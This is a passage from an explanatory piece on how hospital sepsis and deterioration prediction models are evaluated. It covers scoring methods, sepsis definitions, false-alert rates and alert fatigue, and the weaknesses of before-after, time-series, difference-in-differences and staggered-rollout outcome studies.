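The last row of the table concerns septic patients whom the researchers left out. In the first hour of a visit, the model's scores are unreliable until the lab has returned a complete blood count, so Epic recommends discarding them. The researchers excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and before the blood count. That is reasonable for judging how good the scores are, but the hospital got no usable warning about these patients, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Flagging 60% of the remaining 70% means flagging 42% of all cases.

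Wong's team also tested a live system, whose alerts can affect whether a patient is recorded as having sepsis. If a doctor responds to an alert by ordering a blood culture and antibiotics, the patient meets the "suspected infection" half of the definition, and a false alarm may be counted as a correct prediction. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to version 2, which is some evidence against this effect, although version 1 had already been sending alerts at all four sites. Two other teams provided stronger evidence by testing version 2 silently. They got per-stay AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.89, so the feedback can't have inflated the live results by much.

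Epic improved the model in version 2. When Wong's team counted only the scores from before any order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUROC fell by about 0.02 on average, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The same kind of restriction had left version 1 no better than chance at Michigan. Version 2 therefore does more than detect that doctors have already ordered tests or treatment.

### One score per patient, or every score

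Tuttle and colleagues ran version 2 silently at three Boston-area Tufts Medicine hospitals between August and October 2024. Their data covered 31,951 visits, of which 1,049 involved sepsis, and they analysed the same scores in two ways.

The usual way in medical journals is per-patient scoring:

1. For each patient who developed sepsis, take the highest score in the eight hours before it began.
2. For each patient who did not, take the highest score from the whole stay.
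3. Compare the two sets of scores.

This gave an AUROC of 0.86. Per-prediction scoring instead treats the model's output at each point in time as a separate forecast:

1. Starting two hours after the patient arrives, and every hour from then on, take the highest score of the past two hours.
2. Look at the next eight hours. If sepsis begins in that time, the score belongs to a case. Otherwise it belongs to a non-case, even if the same patient develops sepsis two days later.
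3. Calculate the AUROC for each hour since arrival and average the results, with more weight on hours that have more patients.

This gave an AUROC of 0.62.

A hypothetical patient illustrates the difference. She arrives on Monday with heart failure, and her score is above the threshold for five hours a day through Wednesday, though she has no infection. On Thursday she gets pneumonia. Her score crosses the threshold at 6 a.m., and she meets the definition of sepsis at noon. By then her nurses have seen about 15 hours of false warnings and six hours of true ones, but per-patient scoring counts her as one success and no failures because it includes only the eight hours before noon on Thursday.

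Taking the highest score therefore makes the model look better than it is, because it leaves out false alerts in patients who later become septic. It also relies on hindsight, since nobody at the bedside knows at the time which eight hours will matter.

The comparison with non-septic patients is uneven too, because they had fewer chances to set off a false alert than septic patients had to set off a true one. The median non-septic patient at Tufts stayed only 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for the median patient with sepsis, and most non-septic patients went home before the model had produced eight hours of scores. A non-septic patient's highest score comes from the whole stay, which would hurt the model if these patients stayed longer, because a long stay offers many chances for a false alert.

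Wong's per-stay figures have a related weakness, because any alert before sepsis counts as a success, however early it came. Among these successes, a quarter of the first alerts came more than 27 hours before sepsis at MetroHealth and more than 81 hours before at OHSU. Some of these may have been real early warnings, but others were probably false alarms in patients who developed sepsis days later for an unrelated reason.

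The 0.62 also needs some caution because Tufts used the untuned version of the model, and Tuttle's team expects that tuning would have improved the results. Counting every score lowered the AUROC much less at the tuned sites, where Wong still found values of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

Tuning can hardly explain the whole gap, because the untuned model's per-patient AUROC of 0.86 was as good as those at the tuned sites. A more likely explanation is that Tuttle's team compared patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time. Thirty hours after arrival, the patients who are easy to rule out have gone home, and the model has to pick out the septic patient from a group who are all fairly ill. Wong's team appears to have pooled the scores from all hours, which keeps the easy comparisons in. The Tufts average also covers three and a half days, but 72% of the sepsis cases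 began in the first 12 hours, so hours with very few cases probably have a large effect on the average.

Per-prediction scoring can also be too harsh. An alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false under an eight-hour rule, even if a nurse made good use of it. Tuttle's team accepts that the choice of window affects the result and recommends reporting both analyses. A hospital that can get only one should probably ask for the per-prediction figures, since staff receive alerts one at a time, before they know the patient's outcome.

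### Who counts as septic, and who counts as a patient

Even when the scoring method is fixed, the result depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained version 2 on about 250,000 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, with Sepsis-3 as the target. They then tested it silently on 198,494 later visits and checked its scores against three definitions. The PPVs are for alert thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

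| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

AUROC is highest under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis and PPV is highest under Sepsis-3, so a vendor's choice of definition would depend on which metric it wanted to maximize. PPV is lower under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3 because SEP-1 labels fewer than half as many patients as septic, so more of the alerts go to patients who don't qualify.

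Part of the variation in AUROC may arise because the definitions place the start of sepsis at different times. The median time from arrival to the start of sepsis was 5.8 hours under SEP-1, 4.1 hours under Sepsis-3 and 1.7 hours under the CDC's definition. AUROC was also highest under SEP-1 and lowest under the CDC's definition. With a later start, the model has more test results to use and the patient's condition has had more time to become obvious.

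The choice of patients matters about as much as the choice of definition. In Dutta's study, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Counting only patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. The model and the hospitals were the same, but this count excluded the patients who were easy to classify. The PPV rose to 19.5% at the best-balanced threshold for these admissions because sepsis was more common among them, but the model flagged more than a third of the admitted patients.

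Version 1's AUROC also depended on how it was tested. It ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 in the outside tests that Patel and colleagues pooled, but from 0.65 to 0.84 when Wong and colleagues ran the unchanged model silently alongside version 2. Their study used a different definition of sepsis and included many short emergency visits, and both probably raised the score. Since a model can gain more than 0.1 this way without improving, only comparisons on the same patients are worth much. Version 2 beat version 1 in those comparisons at all four sites.

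### Six false alerts for every true one

None of the choices so far changes the basic problem, which is that sepsis is uncommon even among hospital patients. At Tufts, with an alert threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 3.3% of visits involved sepsis. The PPV formula then gives:

PPV = (0.62 × 0.033) ÷ [(0.62 × 0.033) + (0.124 × 0.967)] = 0.0205 ÷ 0.1404 ≈ 14.6%

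Of 1,000 such patients, 33 have sepsis, and the model flags 20 of them. It also flags 120 of the 967 who don't have sepsis. That makes six false alerts for every true one, counting each patient once.

Rearranging the formula shows where the false alerts come from:

false alerts per true alert = [(1 − specificity) ÷ sensitivity] × [(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence]

For Tufts, the ratio of false to true alerts is 0.2 × 29.3, or about 5.9. The 0.2 reflects the model's performance, which isn't bad, since the model is five times as likely to flag a patient with sepsis as one without. The 29.3 reflects only how rare sepsis is, so better software can't reduce it. To get down to one false alert per true one without missing more cases, the model would need a specificity of about 98%.

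Counting every prediction makes the second factor much larger, because a patient is far less likely to develop sepsis in the next eight hours than at some point during the stay. The PPV at Tufts then falls to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

Watching only high-risk patients may not improve a hospital's PPV. At Tufts, 7% of the visits by patients over 69 involved sepsis, ten times the share among those under 34, yet the PPV was lower in the older group, at 14% against 23%. Old people who are ill for other reasons often have abnormal blood tests and vital signs, and the model flagged almost a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones.

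Raising the threshold improves the PPV only up to a point. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the PPV never got above 50%, even at scores so high that few patients reached them.

### What staff do with the alerts

Alert fatigue is the standard explanation when staff don't respond to alerts, and some hospitals record very low response rates. At Yale New Haven Health, the Epic sepsis model produced more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023, about 460 a day, and staff acknowledged 13% of them. A Yale nurse practitioner gave these figures in a webinar, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024). AgileMD's eCART is the rival product that Yale adopted, so the company had a commercial reason to publicise the figures.

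Other sepsis systems have done much better. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the TREWS model produced 31,591 alerts in two years at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, and staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them. Staff agreed that the patient had sepsis in 38% of those evaluations. At two emergency departments in San Diego, the COMPOSER model sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that nurses closed about 6% of these without responding.

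Fewer false alerts may lead staff to pay more attention, but these hospitals also differ in how the alert looks, who receives it, how much training staff had and what counts as a response, and any of these could affect the results. A nurse can acknowledge an alert with one click and never go to the bedside. A doctor who dismisses an alert may have considered it first, since with a PPV of 15%, a doctor who judged every alert correctly would dismiss 85% of them.

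The number of alerts can also rise sharply without any change to the software. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted version 1's alerts before and after Covid-19 arrived. Three weeks before their first Covid case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts on an average day. Three weeks after it, they had 35% fewer patients and 43% more alerts. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, partly because the hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

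The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts that April after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers did not measure how accurate the alerts were or how staff responded to them, although this is often told as a story about alert fatigue. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the study "does not quantify alert fatigue".

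A direct measurement of how clinicians respond as alerts pile up has to come from outside sepsis care. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received nearly 1.3 million reminders about things like flu vaccines and diabetes tests over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of them. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. The likelihood fell a further 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year.

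Ancker's team also tested whether clinicians tire of an alert over time. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for the winter flu vaccine, and acceptance probably fell because many patients had already been vaccinated by late in the season. On this evidence, the problem is the number of alerts and repeats, rather than how long clinicians have been seeing an alert.

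But Ancker's team points out that other studies disagree. In an earlier study, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks as if they were tiring of the alerts. An influential review of drug-safety alerts found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

Ancker's team did not measure false alerts either. Because they had more than a million reminders to check, they used repeated reminders as a stand-in for uninformative ones. They also compared different clinicians, and those who got more reminders per visit may have differed in other ways. Their findings may not apply to early-warning models, because a reminder about a flu vaccine is much less urgent than a warning that a patient may be dying.

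Most of the remaining evidence is self-reported by staff. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, nurses who reported a higher rate of false alarms from bedside equipment also scored higher for alarm fatigue, but an exhausted nurse may well remember more alarms as false. Many trainee doctors find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*.

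Staff are unlikely to keep responding promptly to alerts that are wrong six times out of seven, but none of these studies changed a sepsis model's false-alert rate and then measured what staff did. A hospital that doubles its PPV can reasonably hope for a better response, but it cannot reliably predict the size of the improvement.

### What silencing and nurse checks can fix

The simplest remedy is to silence the model for a patient for some hours after each alert. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence for version 2, the total number of alerts fell substantially but the PPV stayed low. Silencing removes repeats of both true and false alerts, so the next alert is no more likely to be correct. Fewer repeats would still be worthwhile if Ancker's findings carry over to sepsis.

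Silencing alerts after a false one can also hide a later true one, and how often this happens depends on when the false alerts occur. At Tufts, 13.6% of the scores in the first two hours of a visit were high enough for an alert, compared with 2% to 3% later on. Suppose a man triggers a false alert at noon, shortly after arriving, and the system mutes his alerts until eight in the evening. If he starts to develop sepsis at four, staff won't see the alert for it. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute reduced the per-prediction AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, and they think this happened because early false alerts hid later true ones.

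The 0.53 means that an accuracy figure for the unmuted model doesn't describe the system that staff use. A system that mutes alerts may still be more useful than a coin toss, because the calculation gives no credit for the noon alert, which might have led a nurse to watch the man more closely all afternoon.

A nurse check works differently because it adds information the model lacks, such as how the patient looks and whether there is an obvious source of infection. Suppose a nurse screens all 140 alerts for the 1,000 Tufts patients, of which 20 are true and 120 are false. If she passes on 90% of the true alerts and rejects 80% of the false ones (both percentages are invented), the doctor hears about 18 patients with sepsis and 24 without. The PPV rises from about 15% to 43%, but the share of septic patients who reach the doctor through the system falls from 62% to 55%, and nurses have to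 do 140 assessments.

Ochsner Health, a hospital group based in Louisiana, tried this with Epic's model at 14 sites in 2022. An alert prompted the nurse to check whether the patient's symptoms suggested an infection, whether at least two warning signs were present and whether any organ was newly failing. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) reports that nurses began 1,959 of these screenings in six months and found all three in 237 patients. Staff started the sepsis treatment protocol for 39 of them.

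Fixler's team calculates that staff acted on 16.5% of the sepsis alerts, and compares that favourably with 8.4% to 12.1% for all of Ochsner's alerts. But response rates, like accuracy figures, depend on the denominator. The 16.5% is 39 of the 237 patients whom a nurse had already judged likely to have sepsis. Dividing the same 39 by the 1,959 screenings gives 2%.

The screening spared doctors many alerts but moved the work to the nurses. Duke reduced the load on ward staff by sending its Sepsis Watch alerts to a separate team of rapid response nurses. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that Duke's planners had concluded from an earlier system that frontline staff were too tired of alerts to be the right recipients. This arrangement requires a hospital to have a rapid response team with nurses to spare.

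Nurses can also be wrong, and at Ochsner a single "no" from a nurse silenced that patient's alerts for 24 hours, three times as long as the mute that did so much damage in the Tufts analysis. A nurse's check can't help patients the model never flags, who made up 38% of those with sepsis at Tufts.

It also can't make a late alert early. Ochsner's software held back alerts for patients on antibiotics, but staff still recorded that 182 of the 237 patients who passed the nurses' screening were already getting appropriate treatment.

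## Comparing outcomes before and after deployment

A hospital that wants to know whether its alerts save lives usually starts with a before-after study, comparing deaths in the months before it switched the model on with deaths in the months after. This is convenient because the hospital already has the records and doesn't have to withhold the system from some wards. Often no other study is possible, because the software is already running everywhere by the time somebody asks the question.

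The comparison assumes that, without the model, the later patients would have died at the same rate as the earlier ones. But the two groups are months or years apart, and a hospital can change a lot in that time.

### How deaths can fall without help from the model

Mortality may already have been falling before deployment. If better treatment lowers deaths from sepsis a little every year, any software installed during the decline will seem to work, even if it has no effect.

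Hospitals also tend to make other changes when they introduce the software. UC San Diego spent about six months preparing its emergency departments for the COMPOSER sepsis model, and Boussina and colleagues describe surveys of the nurses, teaching sessions and repeated changes to the alert. A hospital may be happy to credit the whole package, but the training alone might help nurses spot more sepsis, and a before-after study can't separate that effect from the model's.

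Hospitals sometimes buy an alert system after a bad year. Suppose a ward that averages 10 cardiac arrests a year has 16 by bad luck. Its managers buy the system, and the next year there are 10 again. Arrests have fallen by 38%, but they would have fallen without the system. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, tested automated vital-sign alerts on two wards of a British hospital. They chose the wards partly for their high rates of cardiac arrest and transfer to critical care. Cardiac arrests fell from 14 to 2, and mortality from 8.1% to 6.5%. Wards chosen for high rates tend to improve anyway, through regression to the mean. That may be less of a problem here, because the high rates seem to date from before the control year, and rates may already have been closer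 to normal by then. Cases of severe sepsis that began on the wards also fell, from 21 to 1. That is a large drop to attribute to pager alerts, and a change in how staff recorded sepsis seems at least as likely an explanation.

The mix of patients can change too, as it did when hospitals cancelled routine operations early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Any study that compares outcomes from 2019 and 2021 is comparing different populations. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the patient record, such as age and diagnosis.

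The last problem is that an alert can lead a hospital to record a mild infection as sepsis, because of the tests and antibiotics that follow it. The same problem affects accuracy tests of live systems. Before deployment, the same patient would have recovered without being counted as a sepsis case. Few such patients die, so including them lowers the death rate among patients recorded as having sepsis, even if every patient fares the same as before.

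### A 22% fall with nobody saved

Two of these errors add up in the following hypothetical example. In the year before a hospital introduces an alert, it records 1,000 sepsis cases and 100 deaths. Mortality has been declining for years, and the next 1,000 cases would include 90 deaths with or without the alert. After the hospital turns the alert on, doctors also test and treat 200 mildly ill patients who now count as septic. Four of them die, as they would have without the alert.

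| | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would have counted as septic anyway | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths among them | 100 | 90 |
| Mild cases that the alert adds | 0 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 0 | 4 |
| Measured mortality | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% | 94 ÷ 1,200 = 7.8% |

Measured mortality has fallen by 22%, from 10% to 7.8%, but the alert saved no lives. The existing trend accounts for 1.0 percentage point of the fall, and the mild cases account for the other 1.2. The hospital could still claim that the alert saved 26 lives, because 94 of the 1,200 patients died, and 120 would have died at the old rate.

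The second error shows up in the number of cases. If recorded sepsis jumps by 20% in the month an alert goes live, the hospital should suspect a change in labeling before it credits the software with better outcomes. It can also count deaths among everyone admitted through the emergency department, whatever their diagnosis, because an alert has much less influence over who is in that group. But most of those patients never had sepsis, so a real benefit is harder to detect among deaths from other causes.

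### The same mistake with rapid response teams

Hospitals had earlier made similar comparisons for rapid response teams, which are groups of doctors and nurses with intensive care skills who go to a ward when a patient there gets worse. In 2003, Rinaldo Bellomo and colleagues reported that cardiac arrests at Austin Hospital in Melbourne had fallen by about two-thirds after the hospital introduced such a team. Other hospitals reported similar results, and the teams spread.

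The MERIT trial, published in 2005, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce a medical emergency team or to carry on as before. The two groups did not differ significantly in their combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. But cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the study across the hospitals as a whole. A hospital that introduced a team and looked only at its own figures could easily have credited the team with any improvement.

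Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, cites a study of 292 Australian hospitals. Mortality was already falling before the hospitals adopted a rapid response system and kept falling afterwards, with some additional improvement among low-risk patients.

The teams could still be useful despite MERIT's results, because staff often failed to call them to patients who met the criteria, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. But MERIT showed that improvements like Melbourne's could not simply be credited to the teams. Researchers who can't run a trial have since used several methods to estimate what would have happened without the intervention.

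### Projecting the old trend forward

An interrupted time series replaces the single "before" figure with a series of them, usually one a month. The researchers fit a line to the months before the launch, extend it past the launch, and compare it with what happened. In its simplest form, the model is

death rate in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × (1 after launch, 0 before) + *d* × (months since launch),

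where *a* and *b* describe the old trend, *c* is a sudden change at the launch and *d* is a change in the slope afterwards. If mortality at the invented hospital had been 12%, then 11%, then 10%, the line would predict 9% for the next year, and the alert would get no credit for the fall from 10% to 9%.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else affecting deaths changed when the software arrived. It therefore can't account for relabelling or a training course in the launch month. At the invented hospital, it would still credit the alert with the drop from 9% to 7.8%.

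Boussina and colleagues used an elaborate version of this method for COMPOSER. They studied 6,217 adults at two San Diego emergency departments who met the Sepsis-3 definition within 12 hours of arriving. Of these, 5,065 came in the 705 days before the launch in December 2022, and 1,152 in the 145 days after it. The statistical model, a Bayesian structural time series, came out of Google, and analysts often use it to estimate how much an advertising campaign raised sales. It learns from the months before the launch how mortality varies with its own recent trend and with other factors, then predicts the later months as if the launch had never happened. In San Diego those factors were:

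- the season and how busy the departments were
- patients' age, sex and existing illnesses
- how far their organs were failing when sepsis began
- whether they had Covid-19
- which of the two departments they went to.

The model predicted that 11.4% of the later patients would die without the alerts, but 9.5% died. The difference is 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative reduction of 17%, or 22 fewer deaths than predicted over five months.

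However, mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The other 1.1 points, more than half of the reported benefit, come from the model's prediction that mortality would rise to 11.4%.

That prediction is plausible, since the later period ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But the model's data covered only two winters, one of them incomplete, and both fell during the pandemic. The figures were also monthly, so only about 23 points were available to estimate a trend, a seasonal pattern and the influence of everything on the list.

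Adjustments of this kind can't replace a comparison with a hospital that went through the same winter without COMPOSER. The study had no such hospital because all of the university's emergency departments used the model. The researchers say no other quality-improvement projects were running at the time, which removes one rival explanation, but the training that came with COMPOSER remains another.

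Relabelling is another possible explanation. The departments saw about 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it, an increase of 11%. If the extra patients had all been mild cases who survived, they alone would have lowered mortality from 10.3% to 9.3%. But winter could also explain the increase, and the typical patient had the same organ failure score and lactate level in both periods. The researchers also counted only patients who received at least four days of antibiotics, which should have excluded many who were treated briefly after a false alarm. Relabelling is probably not the main explanation, but a modest amount of it would be hard to detect in these figures.

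The process measures don't account for 22 lives either. The share of patients who got all the recommended early steps (lactate tests, cultures, antibiotics and fluids) on time was 5 points higher than predicted, or about 58 more patients. At a death rate of 11.4%, about seven of them would have died. Even if full treatment had saved all seven, 15 of the 22 would remain unexplained. Better treatment could still account for more of the 22. The 58 may have been sicker than average, and the measure misses some improvements, because antibiotics given after one hour instead of two count as "on time" either way.

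In *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the study, Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) praise the San Diego team for measuring deaths, which few developers of such models do. They point out that mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, an urban "safety net" hospital. They suggest that patients at the other, which takes the most complex cases, may have been too ill for faster treatment to help. Chance could also explain the difference, because only about 109 patients died across both sites after the launch.

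Their other worry is the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are being watched. Nurses may have responded well to the alerts for five months because they knew about the study, and may not keep it up. Boussina's team itself calls for randomised trials at several hospitals. The study gives some reason to think that COMPOSER helped patients, but much less to think that it cut deaths by 17%.

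### Subtracting the change on other wards

A comparison group that never got the system gives a more direct estimate of what would have happened anyway. In a difference-in-differences study, the researchers calculate

effect = (change where the system was running) − (change where it was not).

This method assumes that, without the system, death rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. The comparison group must also be unaffected by the system. If doctors pick up better habits on a ward with alerts and take them to a ward without alerts, the subtraction will underestimate any real benefit.

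Suppose the invented hospital has a neighbour with no alert, where mortality also falls from 10% to 9%. Subtracting the neighbour's change removes the trend but leaves the 1.2 points due to mild cases, because the neighbour had no alert to add them. The hospital would still report a benefit that isn't there.

CHARTWatch shows how much a comparison group can change a headline result. The software predicts death or transfer to intensive care, and St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced it on its general internal medicine ward in the autumn of 2020. In *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), Unity Health Toronto, the hospital's parent organisation, announced a "significant 26 per cent reduction" in unanticipated deaths. The underlying study, by Amol Verma and colleagues in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, covered 13,649 admissions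 to general medicine and 8,470 to heart, lung and kidney units that didn't have the software.

The SGEM (2024), a podcast and website that reviews emergency medicine research, gives the results for each group. The difference-in-differences figure is from *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of causal studies by Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026).

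| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Adjusted risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, with CHARTWatch | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| Heart, lung and kidney units, without it | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |
| Difference-in-differences | | | 0.79 (0.50–1.24) |

The 26% comes from the top row alone. Deaths also fell by an estimated 11% on the units without the software, though that could be chance. Adjusting for these comparison units lowers the estimated benefit only slightly, to 21%, but the interval now runs from halving the risk of death to raising it by about a quarter. The comparison units had fewer than 200 deaths in total, so their change is uncertain, and subtracting one uncertain change from another makes the result more uncertain.

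This leaves open whether CHARTWatch had a large benefit or none, so it isn't evidence that CHARTWatch failed. Unity Health Toronto's headline didn't reflect that uncertainty. Even the before-after result was barely significant. The SGEM calculates that it would not have been significant if seven patients had had a different outcome.

There is also reason to doubt that the two groups of wards would have followed parallel paths. Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) report in *From compute to care* that the hospital planned to launch CHARTWatch in March 2020 but postponed it because of the pandemic. General medicine was mainly responsible for ward patients with Covid, and the hospital altered the ward physically, moved some patients to other units and set up new care teams. Verma's team excluded patients with Covid or influenza from the study, but the remaining patients were still treated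 during these changes, and the heart, lung and kidney units may not have changed in similar ways. The resulting bias could make CHARTWatch look either better or worse than it was.

The study counted only non-palliative deaths, which creates a separate problem. CHARTWatch also sends the palliative care team a daily email listing patients newly at high risk, and the team asks those patients' doctors whether a consultation would help. Because of the email, an 84-year-old man with advanced heart failure who would have died under ordinary care might instead die on the same day under palliative care. His care may well be better, perhaps with less distress, but the study would count one fewer death even though he lived no longer. Subtracting the change in the comparison units doesn't correct for this, because those units got no such email. Counting all deaths, including palliative ones, would avoid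 the problem.

Four of the study's authors co-invented CHARTWatch and may later acquire stakes in Signal1, the start-up that bought it. The SGEM treats this as a reason for more scepticism, not as proof of bias. It raises these concerns even though its guest on the episode was Unity Health's director of AI commercialisation.

Researchers can partly check the parallel trends assumption by comparing the two groups' trends in the years before the launch. Kosmidis and colleagues describe a study of 94 American nursing homes that added an AI feature to their record software and 124 that used the same software without it. Sixteen of 18 quality measures improved more at the homes with the feature, but only 11 of those 16 passed the study's test for parallel trends. On the other five, the two groups' trends may already have differed before the launch. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the feature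 caused the improvement, because two groups can follow similar trends for years and then diverge for reasons unrelated to the software.

### Switching on one hospital at a time

Hospital groups with many sites rarely launch software everywhere on the same day. In a staggered rollout, evaluators can use the hospitals still waiting to track the general trend in mortality, and each of these hospitals later joins the group with the system. A reform or a mild winter that coincides with one launch is unlikely to coincide with all of them.

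Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital operator, introduced its Advance Alert Monitor this way at 19 hospitals in northern California between August 2016 and January 2019. Every hour, the software uses a logistic regression to estimate each ward patient's risk of death or an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours, and it sends an alert when that risk reaches 8%. At that threshold it catches about half of the patients who deteriorate and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

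The alerts go to specially trained nurses at a remote site and are not shown to ward staff. The remote nurses review the patient's chart and, if necessary, phone a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and contacts the doctor. The rapid response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no patients of their own, so someone always has time to act on an alert.

Escobar's team dealt with the labelling problem by running the same formula over the old records of hospitals that didn't yet have the program, to find the patients who would have set off an alert. Whether a patient belonged in either group therefore depended on recorded measurements, not on whether a doctor had made a diagnosis. This gave 15,487 hospital stays with a real alert and 28,462 that would have set one off if the program had been running.

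Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the patients with a real alert had died, compared with 20.4% of the others, a relative difference of 23%. The team then compared each hospital with its own past, allowing for the general trend in mortality across all 19. In April 2018, for example, eight hospitals had the program, and the 11 still waiting for it helped to show the mortality trend at that time. The team also adjusted for age, diagnosis and severity of illness. The adjusted reduction was 16% (confidence interval 10% to 22%), which is more than a quarter smaller than the crude difference but still too large to attribute to chance.

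Escobar estimates that 3.0 deaths were avoided per 1,000 patients on the wards. With about 153,000 stays a year, that would be roughly 460 deaths avoided a year, although the paper gives 520.

The calculation assumes that the hospitals shared the same underlying trend, and that the order of the launches was unrelated to how each hospital's mortality was about to change. Kaiser randomized the order only for the first three hospitals, where it expected the most deaths and other bad outcomes. For the remaining 16, the order depended on geography and on where the installation teams could go next. That order could be related to mortality trends, because a hospital where software is easy to install may also be well run in other ways, and may have been improving faster.

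Crude mortality fell at all 19 hospitals. The hospitals that launched late tended to have the biggest falls, but their figures are the least reliable because several of them had fewer than 200 patients with real alerts. The analysis also counted patients with missing or incomplete follow-up as survivors, which would make mortality look lower at a hospital that launched a few weeks before the study ended. Such patients were probably too few to affect the overall result much.

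Patients who never reached the alert threshold provide a check on whether care was improving generally, since they should have benefited from that too. Their risk of death was 0.97 times what it would otherwise have been (interval 0.93 to 1.02), so there was little sign of a general improvement in survival. But they had slightly fewer admissions to intensive care, which suggests that something besides the alerts was changing.

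Escobar's team could not find out how the program saved lives. They found no clinically important differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave, or what they agreed with patients about resuscitation. The team accepted that a broad change in the hospitals' culture might be responsible, "rather than the intervention per se". Survival among patients without alerts is evidence against a change that affected everyone, but not against one that made staff respond faster to the sickest patients. New nurses with no other duties could have had that effect even with a much cruder model or no model at all.

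Even so, this is much stronger evidence than the studies of COMPOSER or CHARTWatch provide. It covers far more deaths, includes a comparison with hospitals that didn't have the program in the same months, and counts every death within 30 days of an alert, so moving a dying patient to palliative care afterwards can't improve the figures. Kaiser could easily have removed the doubt about the order of the launches by choosing it at random for all 19 hospitals, which would have made the rollout a stepped-wedge trial.

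## Comparing answered with unanswered alerts, and patients either side of the threshold

Kaiser could compare its first hospitals with others that were still waiting for the program. A hospital group that has already switched its alerts on everywhere can't do that, but it can compare patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts did not, or patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it. Both designs need only ordinary hospital records. The first design is much weaker, because staff behaviour determines which group a patient ends up in.

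### What the TREWS study compared

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a sepsis model used at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. When it sends an alert, a clinician can open the alert and record whether the patient has sepsis. Roy Adams and colleagues published the main study of patient outcomes in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients during the study, and the analysis covered the 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics.

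Adams's team compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours (the answered group) with all the rest (the unanswered group). The unanswered group therefore also includes patients whose alert a clinician opened and dismissed. After the team adjusted for how ill the patients were and how their illness had presented, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the answered group (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative difference of 18.7%. Those two differences imply adjusted death rates of roughly 14% in the answered group and 18% in the unanswered group.

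All 6,877 patients in the study were in hospitals that used TREWS, and TREWS flagged every one of them. The study compares two ways in which clinicians responded to an alert, and has no comparison group without TREWS. Many readers have nevertheless taken the result to mean that TREWS cut deaths by almost a fifth. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, write that acting on the alerts "reduced" mortality, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial.

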